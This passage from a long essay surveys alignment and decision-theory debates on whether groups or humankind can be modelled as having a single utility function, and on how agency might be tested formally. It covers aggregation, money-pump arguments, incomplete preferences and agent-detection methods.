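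Kosoy pointed out that a machine maximising the inferred function over a larger set of options would still reach an efficient result, but not necessarily the bargain the members would have made. Suppose Ada and Bram would each get 0 without an agreement. Under Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, they would keep c, with a product of 0.36, and reject d, with a product of 0.1. A machine that had settled on a weight of 0.6 for Ada would choose d. Kosoy wasn't sure how serious a flaw this was.

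Suppose the committee had chosen e when c was available. Both members prefer c, so no weights between 0 and 1 explain the choice, but negative weights do. With a weight of −0.5 for each member, e is worth −0.3, a and b are worth −0.5 and c is worth −0.6, so the committee seems to want its members to do badly. An observer who isn't limited to weighted sums could also give e the value 1 and every other option 0. In both cases, a machine acting on the inferred function would pursue something that neither member wants.

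### Committees that have not reached an efficient compromise

Christiano replied that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise, so assuming one leaves the difficulty unsolved. He saw no way to infer the right compromise from a committee's actual decisions except to work out how its members would reflect and follow that reflection to its end. He preferred to do this explicitly, by defining what people want as what they would conclude after very long deliberation. This definition requires predicting their deliberation, but it doesn't require a theory of what kind of agent they are.

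Kosoy answered that a good method of inference would favour the results of longer deliberation without anyone having to describe the deliberation in detail. She saw no difference in principle between an imperfectly rational person and an imperfectly rational committee. Her example was someone who wants whichever pill works and starts out 90 per cent sure that homeopathic pills do. A controlled trial then favours conventional medicine. If he has to decide at once, he doesn't connect the trial with the question of which pill works, and takes the homeopathic one. If he has time to think, he makes the connection and takes the conventional pill.

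If he usually decides in a hurry, a count of his choices suggests that he likes homeopathy. But if he wants a pill that works and started with a mistaken belief, that explains both his hurried and his considered choices, and it implies that he is better off with the conventional pill. Kosoy conceded that someone who looks for goals and mistaken beliefs at the same time may fit the data too closely, but she hoped the right theory would avoid this.

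Her answer works if Ada and Bram chose e because they overlooked or misjudged c. But groups often reach bad results without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Ada and Bram lead rival countries, and each must decide whether to build more weapons. The result is c if neither does, a if only Ada does, b if only Bram does, and e if both do. Ada is better off building them whatever Bram decides, since she gets 1 instead of 0.6 if he doesn't build and 0.3 instead of 0 if he does. The same is true for Bram, so both build more weapons and the result is e.

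This is a prisoner's dilemma. Longer deliberation won't necessarily help, because each leader has already chosen the best response to the other. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy suggested that several agents might effectively behave as one through *superrationality*. Each agent expects the others to reason the same way, so it chooses what would be best if everyone chose it. Superrational leaders would both disarm. The long history of arms races suggests that real leaders often don't reason like this, so an observer who concludes that they prefer c is assuming something about how they ought to reason.

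Human history includes many outcomes like e, such as wars and fisheries that collapsed because every fleet kept fishing. Kosoy's derivation doesn't apply to these outcomes because they are not efficient. And if humankind as a whole could never have chosen peace, its wars don't reveal a preference.

Even where humankind's conduct is efficient, the weights inferred from it may reflect only who had power. If Ada and Bram's committee had chosen a, Ada's weight would have to be at least 0.6, whether the members agreed that her interests mattered more or she simply overruled Bram. Someone who inferred weights from the world's conduct in 1800 would have given enslaved people almost no weight, and a machine that acted on those weights would have kept them enslaved.

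### Whether differences in power cancel out over time

*How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a post on LessWrong, raises the more hopeful possibility that humankind has been pursuing something like human flourishing throughout its history, very approximately, which would help explain why life has mostly improved. Suppose some people love pizza and hate seafood, and others the reverse. If the pizza lovers rule for one century and the seafood lovers for the next, their particular tastes may cancel out while both groups advance tasty food in general. The post presents this idea tentatively and acknowledges that there may be too much noise for it to be useful.

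The differences would cancel out only if power changed hands in the right way, and young children and people who haven't been born never hold power. The improvement in living conditions also has a simpler explanation, since useful knowledge accumulates and spreads even among people with no common aim. For example, a vaccine developed to protect one country's army may later protect children everywhere.

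A commenter on *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* objected that people who agree in the abstract may still disagree about every actual decision. The reply described a world with six possible states. Two people both much prefer states 1, 2 and 3 to states 4, 5 and 6, but one likes state 1 best and the other likes state 3 best. They agree completely at the abstract level, and state 2 is an obvious compromise. The commenter answered that they might fight over states 1 and 3 instead. I think the commenter is right that the agreement isn't enough, because the two people still need a way to choose among the first three states, and a fight could land them in state 4.

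If people's most abstract values do differ, the post proposes maximising the product of their utilities instead of the sum, to spread the benefits more evenly. For Ada and Bram, this favours c, with a product of 0.36, over a, with a product of 0. But a vNM utility function has no natural zero point, so someone would have to choose one for every person on Earth. Adding 1 to all of Bram's utilities changes none of his preferences, but it raises the products to 0.96 for c and 1 for a, so the rule then favours a.

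### Who counts as a member

Yudkowsky proposed starting with everyone alive today and letting their combined volition decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He used infants to explain why the machine shouldn't extrapolate each individual separately. A six-month-old doesn't wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating its mind alone might produce an extremely capable infant. Most adults would probably want a say in that. But under this proposal, the machine's programmers choose to let the adults alive today decide on behalf of everyone else.

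A majority of humankind may also turn against a minority. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20 per cent of people cared about kindness. The other 80 per cent might then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or might exclude the 20 per cent altogether. He refused to prevent this by adding a list of rights, because he expected to get some of them wrong and because the list would let the programmers overrule humankind. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to go ahead.

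PreDCA, Kosoy's 2022 proposal for a machine that infers its user's goals, identifies that user by cause and effect. Soto (2022) explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* that the machine first looks for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, but perhaps also her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded Earth. The machine then narrows the list, for example by looking for agents whose actions affect it almost immediately and by using a rough model of how humans think. It infers the user's utility function only from what she did before the machine existed, so it gains nothing by changing her.

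With several users, the machine would maximise a weighted combination of their utility functions. The designers would then be constructing the group's utility function, because someone has to supply the weights. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy assumed a single user for simplicity and left groups "as an exercise to the reader". She applied Nash bargaining to the different people who might be the user when the machine is uncertain, not to several people it is meant to serve.

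She also speculated in a footnote that the machine might arrange cooperation among everyone who could affect whether it or similar machines were created. This could include a great many people, but such influence is a strange basis for deciding who belongs to humankind. An engineer at an AI company can affect the creation of such a machine far more than a farmer in Malawi can, and people born afterwards can't affect it at all. If bargaining power depended on this influence, the machine would reproduce the inequality that makes humankind's past conduct a poor guide to its values.

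PreDCA could also preserve present values for too long. One requirement Soto lists for it is that serving the people alive now leaves room for later moral progress, or that locking in their values turns out to be acceptable. In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, he adds that human behaviour may contain too many systematic biases for a machine to separate what people agree on from the quirks of their civilisation. Studying more people may average out their errors if some overestimate a danger and others underestimate it, but if nearly everyone neglects dangers centuries away, the neglect will still look like a shared value.

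Kosoy and her colleagues may have solved one of the earlier difficulties with her theory, the monotonicity problem, which meant that an agent could not regard any fate as worse than death. She has since added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* saying that they have a seemingly satisfactory solution.

### Letting humankind resolve its own contradictions

In *Humanity as an entity*, Novikov objected that Yudkowsky's proposal builds in too much. He suggested putting all of humankind's contradictory wishes into one self-aware mind and letting it work out what it wants. When wishes conflicted, the mind would ask how people would want it to resolve them. It would extrapolate people's values only because they would want it to, and would stop when they wanted. It might even keep some contradictions, with one part helping a person in a competition while another helps her rival.

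The difference from Yudkowsky's proposal is smaller than it seems, because he also wanted his procedure to be able to rewrite or replace itself. *Humanity as an entity* concedes that the process isn't well defined and that the result may depend on how the mind is first built. The process also needs an initial rule for resolving conflicts, or it would never produce an answer.

The village council shows how much may depend on that rule. Because its majority preferences are circular, each of the three possible voting orders leads to a different project. Councillors who care only about which project wins will rank the orders as they rank the projects, so majority preferences over the orders are circular too. They could then vote on how to choose the order, but the same problem would arise.

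A reader of *Humanity as an entity* similarly doubted that anything would be better at judging its own rules than at judging ordinary questions. Novikov replied that a rule nobody can change is open to manipulation. For example, groups might alter their own minds to care intensely about one issue, or aliens might create trillions of humans who accept them as masters. This is a good reason to make the rule revisable, but people would still have to agree on which changes in human values are genuine.

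### The case against combining preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that no machine should take humankind's combined preferences as its goal. One reason is that the combined result depends on what people are asked. If most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, adding up their answers may show what would please them, but not whether they think, all things considered, that such a model should exist. Giving everyone's answer equal weight can also cause harm, for example if most of the people judging a system's output don't notice antisemitic tropes.

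Someone who favours combining preferences could accept both points and ask better questions, or give more weight to the people most affected. The objection that many people have no complete ranking of the options is harder to answer, since Harsanyi's theorem requires each member to have one. Tan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compare different people's preferences without a further moral argument.

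They add two practical objections. The first is that working out the best plan for everyone would take far too much computation, while markets can sometimes coordinate people with exponentially less. The second is that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner has an incentive to do it, so the attempt would more likely impose the developer's own values. These are good reasons not to build such a planner, but they don't show that humankind has no utility function, since an agent can have a goal, as a chess player does, even when nobody can compute the best way to reach it.

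Kosoy had already replied to the more general claim that humans don't have utility functions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she argues that asking whether a machine is good or safe assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. She compares this with the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use in their calculations even though there is no exact fact about which particles belong to the sun. This is a reasonable defence of approximation for one person deciding what to do. It is less convincing for humankind, because people can decide something together without sharing a ranking of outcomes. For example, a buyer and a seller can sign a contract even though the buyer would prefer a lower price and the seller a higher one.

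Tan and colleagues favour agreements of this kind. They want many AI systems, each following rules that the people affected have negotiated for its particular use, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who disagree can use different ones. Such rules would permit some actions and forbid others without ranking every possible outcome, so they wouldn't amount to a vNM utility function for humankind.

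Negotiated rules can also reflect bargaining power, since people who can manage without an agreement can hold out for better terms, and people who haven't been born can't negotiate at all. Tan and colleagues suggest using rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and that a hypothetical agreement may be enough where there is no actual one. But someone would then have to work out what people would agree to under fairer conditions, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted his machine to do. It should at least be easier to predict what rule people would accept for self-driving cars than what they would want for the whole future of humankind.

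## Whether the risk of exploitation forces a group into one utility function, from 2017

A group that runs on negotiated rules may have no complete ranking of outcomes. Several writers on AI have argued that any system without a consistent utility function, including such a group, wastes resources or lets others exploit it. On this view, competition should eliminate such systems or make them change, so firms and states should come to have utility functions without anyone planning it.

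### Money pumps and wasted resources

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with a case set in 1955. A university offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (C), because the pay is so much higher, so he pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C. But he cares more about rank than about a small difference in pay, so he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, and A to B. He bribes the dean twice more, to swap C for B and then B for A, and ends up with his original contract after paying three bribes.

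The academic followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning another available strategy was better in some way he cares about and worse in none. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that going in circles is only one example of such a strategy. He imagined a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible and finds it offensive to put a price on them. Suppose the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved more lives with the same money. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, his choices fit some fixed price per life, apart from projects too large for his remaining budget. He need not have any price in mind, and several may fit. If he accepts every project below $500,000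 a life, rejects every project above $600,000 and sees none in between, any price between those two figures fits his decisions.

Yudkowsky extended the argument to risk with a version of Allais's gambles. A woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A trader is about to toss a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever a switch selects, which is currently the certain million. She pays a penny to move the switch to the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, because before the toss that setting gives her a 45 per cent chance of $5 million instead of a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. When the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

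Yudkowsky concluded that a system that doesn't visibly waste the things it wants will look as though it has probabilities and a utility function. He acknowledged that his examples were not proofs and referred readers to more rigorous results, such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### Thornley's reply

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, found that none of those results proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to utility functions and don't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments, which construct sets of bets that are certain to lose, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.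 Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

Much therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Thornley's example is someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it, as it would if she were indifferent between the two. A trader might get her to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

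She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley proved that this rule protects her from every such money pump without making her act against her preferences, if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. An organisation could follow the same rule by keeping minutes of the options it turns down.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that coherence theorems plainly exist, whatever they assume. He also found completeness reasonable, and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley had denied only one specific claim about dominated strategies, so Habryka's first point doesn't affect his argument.

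Another reader, Charlie Steiner, thought that an agent following Thornley's rule would eventually look as if it had complete preferences, because its past choices would restrict its later ones. Thornley agreed that this would happen after enough varied choices, but thought it might take a very long time. For example, an agent that chooses the egg over the album can't later swap the egg for a damaged album, but many other comparisons remain open.

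Others objected that decision theory concerns only behaviour, and that the agent's behaviour maximises some function anyway. Thornley replied that the argument then can't be used to predict behaviour, because even someone who keeps paying to swap ice creams, only to end up with the one they started with, may enjoy swapping.

One criticism did lead Thornley to amend the rule. Suppose someone turns down a safe investment for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble fails. She should now accept a safe investment slightly worse than the first if it beats what she has left, but the rule forbids it. He therefore restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learnt nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

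### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had already argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose Ada and Bram are planning a new building for the village and can change the plan only if neither objects.

| Current plan | Ada's utility | Bram's utility | Changes that neither vetoes |
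|---|---|---|---|
| A: sports hall with showers | 3 | 1 | None |
| A⁻: sports hall without showers | 2 | 0 | To A |
| B: theatre | 1 | 3 | None |

The committee will add showers to the sports hall but never remove them, so it ranks the hall with showers (A) above the hall without them (A⁻). Ada objects to replacing either version with the theatre, and Bram objects to replacing the theatre with either version, so the committee will do neither. The theatre is therefore unranked against both versions.

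These preferences can't be represented by giving each plan one number. If the theatre had the same number as both sports halls, A and A⁻ would also have the same number, and the committee wouldn't care about showers, but it does. If the theatre's number differed from either hall's, the committee would accept a swap between those two plans in one direction, but it refuses both directions. Still, a trader can't get the committee to swap A for B and then B for A⁻, because Ada vetoes the first swap.

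Wentworth showed that for any finite list of options, a large enough committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. He thought financial markets were the best real example. Traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off and never decide to redistribute their wealth among themselves. Who is rich depends on past prices. If shares rise and then fall back, investors who sold at the top end up with more of the money, and the market as a whole may hold a different mix of assets even though prices have returned to their earlier level.

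### Agreeing in advance

A committee with vetoes can still miss an opportunity. Suppose the current plan is A⁻, and the builder offers first to replace it with the theatre and then to replace the theatre with A. Ada vetoes the first change, so the committee keeps A⁻, although both members prefer A.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is based on a conversation in which Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, convinced Wentworth that this matters. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that members can gain by signing a contract before they know which offers will come.

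Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the plan is A⁻ and the builder offers B. In the second, the plan is B and the builder offers A. With vetoes, the committee ends up with A⁻ half the time and B half the time, so Ada and Bram each expect 1.5. If Ada gives up her veto in the first situation and Bram gives up his in the second, the committee ends up with B half the time and A half the time, so they each expect 2.

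If the second situation is three times as likely as the first, this contract is bad for Bram, whose expected utility would fall from 2.25 to 1.5. The committee can solve this by drawing lots beforehand, so that Bram has only a one-in-three chance of losing his veto. Ada's expected utility then rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and Bram's from 2.25 to 2.5. The theatre is as likely as before, but the committee gets A whenever it would otherwise have got A⁻.

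Under both contracts, the committee acts as if it were maximising the equally weighted sum of Ada's and Bram's utilities. By that sum, plans A and B are worth 4 each and A⁻ is worth 2, and the committee never ends up with A⁻. Wentworth and Lorell argued more generally that such a contract is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Once the group has no such gaps left, a utility function can represent its preferences. That function might do no more than rank the options, but an efficient agreement that also covered the chances of getting each option would set the members' weights, as it does here.

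### What the contracts require

The agreement needs enforcement, because in the first situation Ada has to accept a drop from 2 to 1 and would rather keep her veto. The members must also foresee which offers may come, and both changes must be possible. Once the village has built the theatre, nobody can swap it for a sports hall, so Ada would gain nothing in return for her concession.

The members must also have similar beliefs. If Ada is 90 per cent sure of the first situation, she expects to lose 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from the contract. If Bram is 90 per cent sure of the second, he expects to lose 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Drawing lots can't make any such contract attractive to both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest adding bets or insurance, so that each is paid in the situation where they have to give way. But Critch found that efficient agreements between people with different beliefs make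 the weights shift with events.

Real contracts leave out much that the parties could have included. In *More is Less*, Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024) argue that the cost of writing contracts and the limits of human foresight can't fully explain this, since contracts often omit events that are easy to foresee and describe. Including an event leaves less to argue about if it happens, but the parties also judge other outcomes against the terms they set for it, which can make renegotiation harder. Private information is another obstacle to efficient agreements. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each keep their valuation secret, and it is uncertain whether they should trade at all, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee an efficient result.

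*Why Not Subagents?* asks why economists who think markets have no single utility function aren't rich, since they could charge a fee for arranging the missing contracts. People do make money this way, by selling insurance and futures. But in 1993 the economist Robert Shiller proposed contracts that would protect people against falls in national income and house prices, and markets for them have either stayed small or never opened. Members of a group can evidently leave such gains unclaimed for decades.

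### Whether avoiding waste completes the preferences

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the committee misses its opportunity because it considers one offer at a time. An agent that looked ahead from A⁻ would see that accepting the theatre leads to A, and would accept both changes even if its preferences were incomplete. This reply works better for a single person than for Ada and Bram, who would need a contract because Bram can veto the change to A once they have switched to the theatre.

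*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Sami Petersen, turns planning ahead into a formal rule. The agent rules out the unacceptable plans among those still available, then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan strictly worse than another it could have chosen, and extended the result to decisions under uncertainty.

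Petersen then asked whether following the rule would gradually complete the agent's preferences. His example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay. If options appear that the agent hadn't considered, its earlier choices may settle some of the new comparisons, but he proved that others always remain unsettled.

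A critic in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule merely completes the preferences at the start, when the agent chooses its plan. The critic has a point if an observer sees only that plan, since an efficient plan can look as if it came from a single utility function. But the agent could equally well have chosen a plan that fits a different function, and it may do so when it faces new options.

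An agent with incomplete preferences may still have to sign contracts like Ada and Bram's. Their first contract replaces A⁻ with B in one situation and B with A in the other, and the committee can't rank either pair. But overall, the contract replaces an even chance of A⁻ or B with an even chance of A or B, which is clearly better. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that rationality requires choosing the better overall chances in cases like this. On this view, the committee should sign even if it never decides how sports halls compare with theatres.

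### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, argued in 2022 that groups shouldn't satisfy independence in the first place. Under his *geometric rationality*, a group works out how much utility each member can expect from a policy, then chooses the policy with the highest geometric average of these amounts. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) builds up this kind of agent from simpler parts. For two members with equal weight, the score is

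√(what Ada expects × what Bram expects).

The sports hall with showers and the theatre each score √(3 × 1), or about 1.7. Tossing a coin between them scores √(2 × 2) = 2, because Ada and Bram each have an expected utility of 2. The group therefore prefers the toss to either building, which violates independence, as in Diamond's example of the kidney patients. The sports hall without showers scores 0, because Bram gets nothing from it. A group that added utilities with equal weights would be indifferent between the sports hall with showers, the theatre and the toss, so it might toss a coin too. An observer could tell the two groups apart only by whether they would pay for the toss.

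That willingness to pay appears to make the geometric group exploitable. If the coin selects the sports hall, the group has a plan that scores 1.7, but another toss would score 2. A trader could keep charging the group for another toss. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that this kind of problem is general. Any decision-maker who always carries out their plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible must satisfy independence.

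In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which keeps the first condition and drops the second. A resolute group builds the sports hall if the coin selects it, because that was the plan. The woman with the switch would pay the first penny and refuse to pay the second. But a resolute agent sometimes has to act against what it would now prefer, and *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects resolute choice. Groups with vetoes may find resolute choice easier than individuals do. Bram would like another toss, but Ada wouldn't, and her veto holds the group to the result.

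LessWrong users resumed the dispute in March 2026. Some critics of independence cited gamblers who bet to maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth, and who almost certainly end up richer than their rivals. Others replied that in the standard case such a gambler is maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of wealth is an ordinary vNM utility function, so the gambler's success is not evidence against independence.

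### Coalitions as agents

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2025 that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate. He wanted a theory that applied at every scale, from the parts of a mind to societies. He doubted that successful coalitions merge into expected-utility maximisers.

Suppose Ada and Bram merge into a single agent that values every slice of cake equally, whoever eats it. If Bram's share costs a penny more to deliver, the agent gives all the cake to Ada. Defenders of merging point out that both could expect slightly more cake before they knew whose share would be cheaper to deliver. Ngo replied that such agreements fail when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. For example, both members would have a reason to understate their delivery costs.

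One critic thought coalitions would be unstable, because the members might draw lots for a leader and adopt the winner's utility function. Ngo answered that drawing lots would be far from efficient. In the earlier committee example, the compromise gave Ada and Bram 0.6 each, while drawing lots would give each an expected utility of only 0.5. This shows that a coalition can do better than a random dictator, but a group that maximised the equally weighted sum of its members' utilities would choose the same compromise. Ngo accepted that the idea needs much more mathematics before it counts as a meaningful theory. Until it predicts which coalitions will form and how they will decide, it is hard to test against firms or countries.

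### Evidence from firms and states

Competition seems to make some firms' decisions more consistent with maximising profit, though not reliably. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller found in 2008 that large firms in the Texas electricity market submitted bids close to the most profitable ones, while small firms' bids were much further off. This may be because large firms had more money at stake and could afford better analysts, rather than because the market had driven careless firms out.

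Professional American football is a harder test, because teams compete fiercely and have a clear goal. In 2006 the economist David Romer studied how teams choose on fourth down between kicking the ball and risking an attempt to keep it. He found that they kicked far more often than would maximise their chances of winning. Teams now kick less often, but the change took more than a decade, even though every game was on television.

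A firm can also be inconsistent about risk without any rival noticing. The economist Richard Thaler asked 23 managers at one company whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million for their division. Only three said yes. Each manager had a sensible reason to avoid a loss that might end a career, but their chief executive wanted all 23 investments. Together they would have earned $11.5 million on average, with less than a 5 per cent chance of an overall loss if their results were independent. This is an anecdote about one company, but it illustrates how a firm can waste money in a way that money pumps don't capture, since no outsider could profit simply by trading with the firm repeatedly.

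The case for states is weaker still, because competition rarely eliminates them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquest has almost never eliminated a state since 1945. Conquest was more common in earlier centuries, but it favoured states that could raise taxes and armies, which a government can do without consistently ranking everything else it does. A country can reverse its energy policy after every election, pay for the cancelled power stations each time, and still survive for a century.

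## Testing whether a system, or a group of systems, is an agent, 2018 to 2026

Competition doesn't reliably give firms and states consistent preferences, so an observer has to check each one separately. From 2018, computer scientists, many of them concerned with AI safety, developed formal tests of agency. Most of these tests turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The researchers designed the earlier tests for a single system, such as a program or a robot, and later tried to test groups.

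### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description lists the system's response to each input. An *agent* description gives a goal, from which the observer predicts the system's behaviour. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A neural network that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its internal settings. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

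The test starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device).

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and M_device is the same average over the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description was a table giving the triangle's next move based on its last move and what was in front of it. In each agent description, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route but made some mistakes.

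| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

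The triangle's clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as the route of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle without a goal would probably not have reached it.

The test's result depends on which descriptions the observer includes. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the test classified it as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. Whether goals can change would also matter in testing a country that changes its government. The test might have classified the triangle that turned at walls differently if "stay near the walls" had been among the possible goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on these choices, and call the resulting probability subjective.

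Counting only a description's length causes another problem, similar to one with Kosoy's score. A device description can consist of a goal and a general program for pursuing it, so it never has to be much longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the comparison fails for a system with very few options. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. The comparison can also make luck look like purpose, because it uses only what the system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly can look as if its goal is to block the pipe.

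"Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al., 2022) proposed that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

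In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenters either start putting the cheese mostly on the left or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to choosing left once it has learnt about the change.

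Such experiments can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no further reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in which experimenters change how one part of a system works, hold the rest fixed, and record what responds. They proved that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals. One assumption is that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation the experimenters create. Experimenters can therefore use the procedure to find out what an agent's utility depends on, but they have to assume that the agent has a utility function.

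A thermostat fails the test because it would follow the same rule even if it controlled an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat and its manufacturer together pass, because the manufacturer would have designed a different thermostat for an air conditioner. Similarly, a restaurant that follows its head office's manual regardless of what its customers do might fail, even though the whole chain passes.

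Humankind has passed something like this test at least once. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible. But nobody can vary the atmosphere at will to see what else humankind would respond to. It is also unclear whether this was one agent adapting or many governments adapting separately. Kenton and colleagues' procedure could not reliably distinguish the two, because it merges agents with the same goal. In a model of a person and a robot that share a utility function, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

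### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a score for how well a utility function predicts a system's choices.

An agent may pursue a goal skilfully or badly, so the score considers every level of success. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. When there is only one decision to make, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to

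e^(β × expected utility of the option).

If β is zero, the choice is completely random. As β grows, the policy picks the best option more and more often, and if β is negative, it favours the worst. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

score = average of [ln(probability the policy gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)].

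For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, against ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese's position.

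The score doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the utility function, and it is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect. Harder problems allow higher scores, because succeeding at them by accident is less likely.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score among many candidate utility functions. They tested this on a program that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When they enlarged the target area, the program's score for its true goal fell because more policies would now reach the target. But its highest score across the candidates stayed high. The program always went to the nearest part of the target, so it looked as though its goal was to reach only that part. A firm that would accept any site near a motorway, but always buys the closest one, could mislead an observer in the same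 way.

The score can't reliably distinguish means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. A firm that can raise its share price only by raising its profits will therefore score at least as high for pursuing profits as for pursuing a higher share price. This helps an observer who can't wait for distant results, but it leaves the firm's final aim unknown.

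MacDermott and colleagues measure utility over outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. If utility could depend on those actions, some utility function would fit any behaviour, and any system that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score. The observer still has to choose which outcomes to include, and the score will be misleadingly low if they leave out outcomes the system pursues.

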